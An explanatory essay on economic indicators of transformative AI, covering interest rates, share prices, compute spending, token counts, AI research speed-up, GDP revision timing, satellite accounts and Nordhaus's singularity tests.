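*AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Maresca, 2026) presents a model in which the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares grows from 6% to over 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that wealth moves to people who own risky assets, while those who set the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. The result depends on who owns which assets, so it does not show that rates would fall in reality, but it does make low real rates weaker evidence against transformative AI than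 the simple rule suggests.

### Why share prices are harder to read

Expectations about AI are hard to infer from share prices, because faster growth can raise both future dividends, which makes shares worth more, and the return investors demand, which makes them worth less. Suppose a company will pay a dividend of $1 next year, investors expect dividends to grow by 2% a year forever, and they demand a return of 6%. The share is worth $1 divided by the 4% difference between those rates, or $25. If AI raises dividend growth to 4% and the return investors demand to 8%, the share is still worth $25. A risk of extinction would lower the share's price, so good and bad news about AI could also cancel out.

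Chow and colleagues call it futile to extract AI forecasts from share prices. One commenter suggested comparing the share prices of AI companies with those of other companies, which would remove the effect of interest-rate changes that apply to both. That comparison could show that investors expect AI companies to earn more, but those earnings might come at other firms' expense. Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent change in Nvidia's share price or the wider American market around model releases.

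Looking at share prices and bond yields together helps a little in judging whether investors expect stronger growth. Roubini, in *Where will the global bond rout hit growth and equities*, treats the rise in both since 2022 as a sign that they do. If yields were rising because governments borrow too much, we would expect share prices to suffer. But the growth investors expect could still be far below what would transform the economy.

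### Indicators from the AI industry

Figures for the AI industry alone can give earlier warning than GDP because they leave out the rest of the economy, which obscures the change. In the two-part model of AI and human output, suppose AI produces 0.1% as much as people do. If AI output triples every year, the year in which total output doubles will start in 6.3 years. If it grows tenfold every year, that year will start in 2.1 years. Someone who could measure AI output directly could forecast this now. Waiting until AI adds one percentage point to GDP growth would cut the warning to 3.8 years with tripling, or about one year with tenfold growth. The forecast is reliable only if AI output keeps growing at the same rate, and nobody measures AI output directly, so we have to rely on rougher indicators.

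| Indicator | How soon figures appear | What can distort it | What a rise would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing | About a month after each quarter; companies also announce plans for the coming year | Totals include other buildings and equipment; firms can rent chips instead of buying them | Companies expect demand for AI |
| Data-centre power | Months later for electricity used; years ahead for planned connections | Developers may request power for one project in several places | More computing is running or planned |
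| Tokens processed | Within days on public marketplaces | Longer answers and pointless automated requests | People and programs are using AI more |
| AI firms' share of business revenue | One to three months; private firms publish when they choose | AI firms' sales to one another | Customers are willing to pay |
| Prices of chips and other inputs | Days to weeks | Factory problems and stockpiling | Demand is growing faster than supply |
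| Speed-up of AI research | No regular schedule | Firms choose what to disclose | AI is helping to improve AI |
| GDP | About a month after each quarter, then years of revisions | Imports, price indices and unpaid services | Recorded output is rising |

Spending on computing comes early because companies must build before they can sell. Andrews and Farboodi cite Wachter and Wachter (2026), who argue that big technology firms' investment makes sense only if they expect high GDP growth, though with great uncertainty. The firms could be wrong, as telecommunications companies were when they laid too much cable in the 1990s.

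Token counts are closer to actual use, though they also rise when answers get longer. Revenue is better evidence of value, but adding up AI companies' sales can count the same money several times. If a customer pays an AI developer $100, the developer pays a cloud company $60, and the cloud company pays Nvidia $40, their revenues total $200 although the customer spent only $100.

The speed-up of AI research is the most important indicator for telling a slow takeoff from a fast one. A speed-up of 2 means researchers make a year's progress in six months. Davidson expected a speed-up of at least 1.3 by the time AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks, so this indicator could rise long before AI spreads through the economy.

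It is also the hardest to measure. Suppose researchers spend 30% of their time writing code and AI makes that ten times faster. Their work would then take 73% as long as before, making them only about 1.4 times faster overall, even if AI writes nearly all the code. Companies know more about this speed-up than outsiders, but they have reasons to exaggerate it to investors and to hide it from competitors and regulators. Independent researchers could test it by giving AI to some research teams and not others, but METR's experience with programmers suggests that few people would now agree to work without AI.

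Korinek gave the Bank of England a list of symptoms of an AI takeoff. The first is rapid scientific progress outside AI, and the second is a fall in the value of mental work compared with other work. Robots that can build more robots then lower the value of physical work, and rapid economic growth comes last. The recent run of mathematical proofs counts as an early symptom on this list, but mathematics may be a poor guide to other sciences because it needs no laboratories or factories.

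### When GDP figures arrive

The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate of American GDP about a month after a quarter ends, and revised estimates one and two months later. It revises the figures again each September, and more thoroughly about every five years. The estimate of a quarter's annualized growth rate has typically changed by about half a percentage point between the first and second releases, and by more than a point in the long run. A later revision could therefore erase an AI effect of one point in a single quarter, or reveal one that earlier estimates missed.

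If growth sped up on 1 October 2026, the first official figure to include it would come out in late January 2027. Releases can also be late. After the 2025 government shutdown, BEA did not publish its first estimate for the third quarter until 23 December, almost three months after the quarter ended. A three-month delay hardly matters if AI's output grows by 10% a year, but if it grows tenfold a year, it increases by 78% in those three months.

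Figures for world output take even longer, because many countries publish theirs late. Anyone applying the four-year test would also have to wait for the four years to end.

### A separate account for AI

Statisticians could measure AI in a satellite account, a set of tables that uses the same basic methods as GDP but covers one part of the economy in more detail. The United States has had such accounts for tourism, outdoor recreation and the digital economy. The new international rules distinguish thematic accounts, which rearrange what GDP already includes, from extended accounts, which add things GDP leaves out.

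In the earlier example of a $1,000 AI service with four users, a thematic account would show the law firm's purchase without adding it to GDP a second time. An extended account could estimate the value of the student's free use and the AI included in office software. With several years of such data, researchers could see whether industries that buy more AI later produce more. Korinek and McKelvey's "AI GDP" is a private attempt at something similar for the AI industry itself.

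A satellite account would help explain a boom, but these accounts are usually published too late to warn of one. BEA, for example, published its digital economy figures for 2022 in December 2023. A quarterly AI account would be more useful, but companies would have to report their sales by type of customer. Agencies also avoid publishing figures that reveal an individual firm's business, which is difficult when an industry has so few large producers.

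### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

William Nordhaus, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at Yale, asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) whether the economy was nearing a point after which computing would make growth accelerate without limit. His answer depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution between information technology and other inputs. If that elasticity is above 1, computing's share of costs rises as computing gets cheaper, and growth can keep accelerating. If it is below 1, other inputs limit growth.

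Nordhaus proposed several signs to watch for. Here are four of them, with the latest American evidence.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth keeps rising | Faster than in 2007–2019, but close to its average since 1947 |
| Capital receives a growing share of income | Workers' share of output is the lowest since 1947 |
| Computers and software make up a growing share of capital | Investment in them has grown while investment in buildings has fallen |
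| Wages grow faster and faster | Workers' falling share means that pay has lagged behind productivity |

Most of Nordhaus's tests were negative. The exceptions were the second and third signs in the table, and when he extended those trends, the singularity was still about a century away. The 2026 evidence is similarly split. Direct estimates of the elasticity also point to bottlenecks, since Demirer and colleagues found a value of only 0.25 for AI and human effort in software.

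Some of the signs are ambiguous. Capital's share can also rise because large companies face less competition, and the wage test works only if workers remain useful alongside the machines. If AI could replace them completely, wages might fall as growth took off. The estimate of a century is the least reliable part because it depends on past trends continuing. An AI that could do the tasks people now have to do would raise the elasticity, so those trends would be a poor guide to how soon growth might accelerate.
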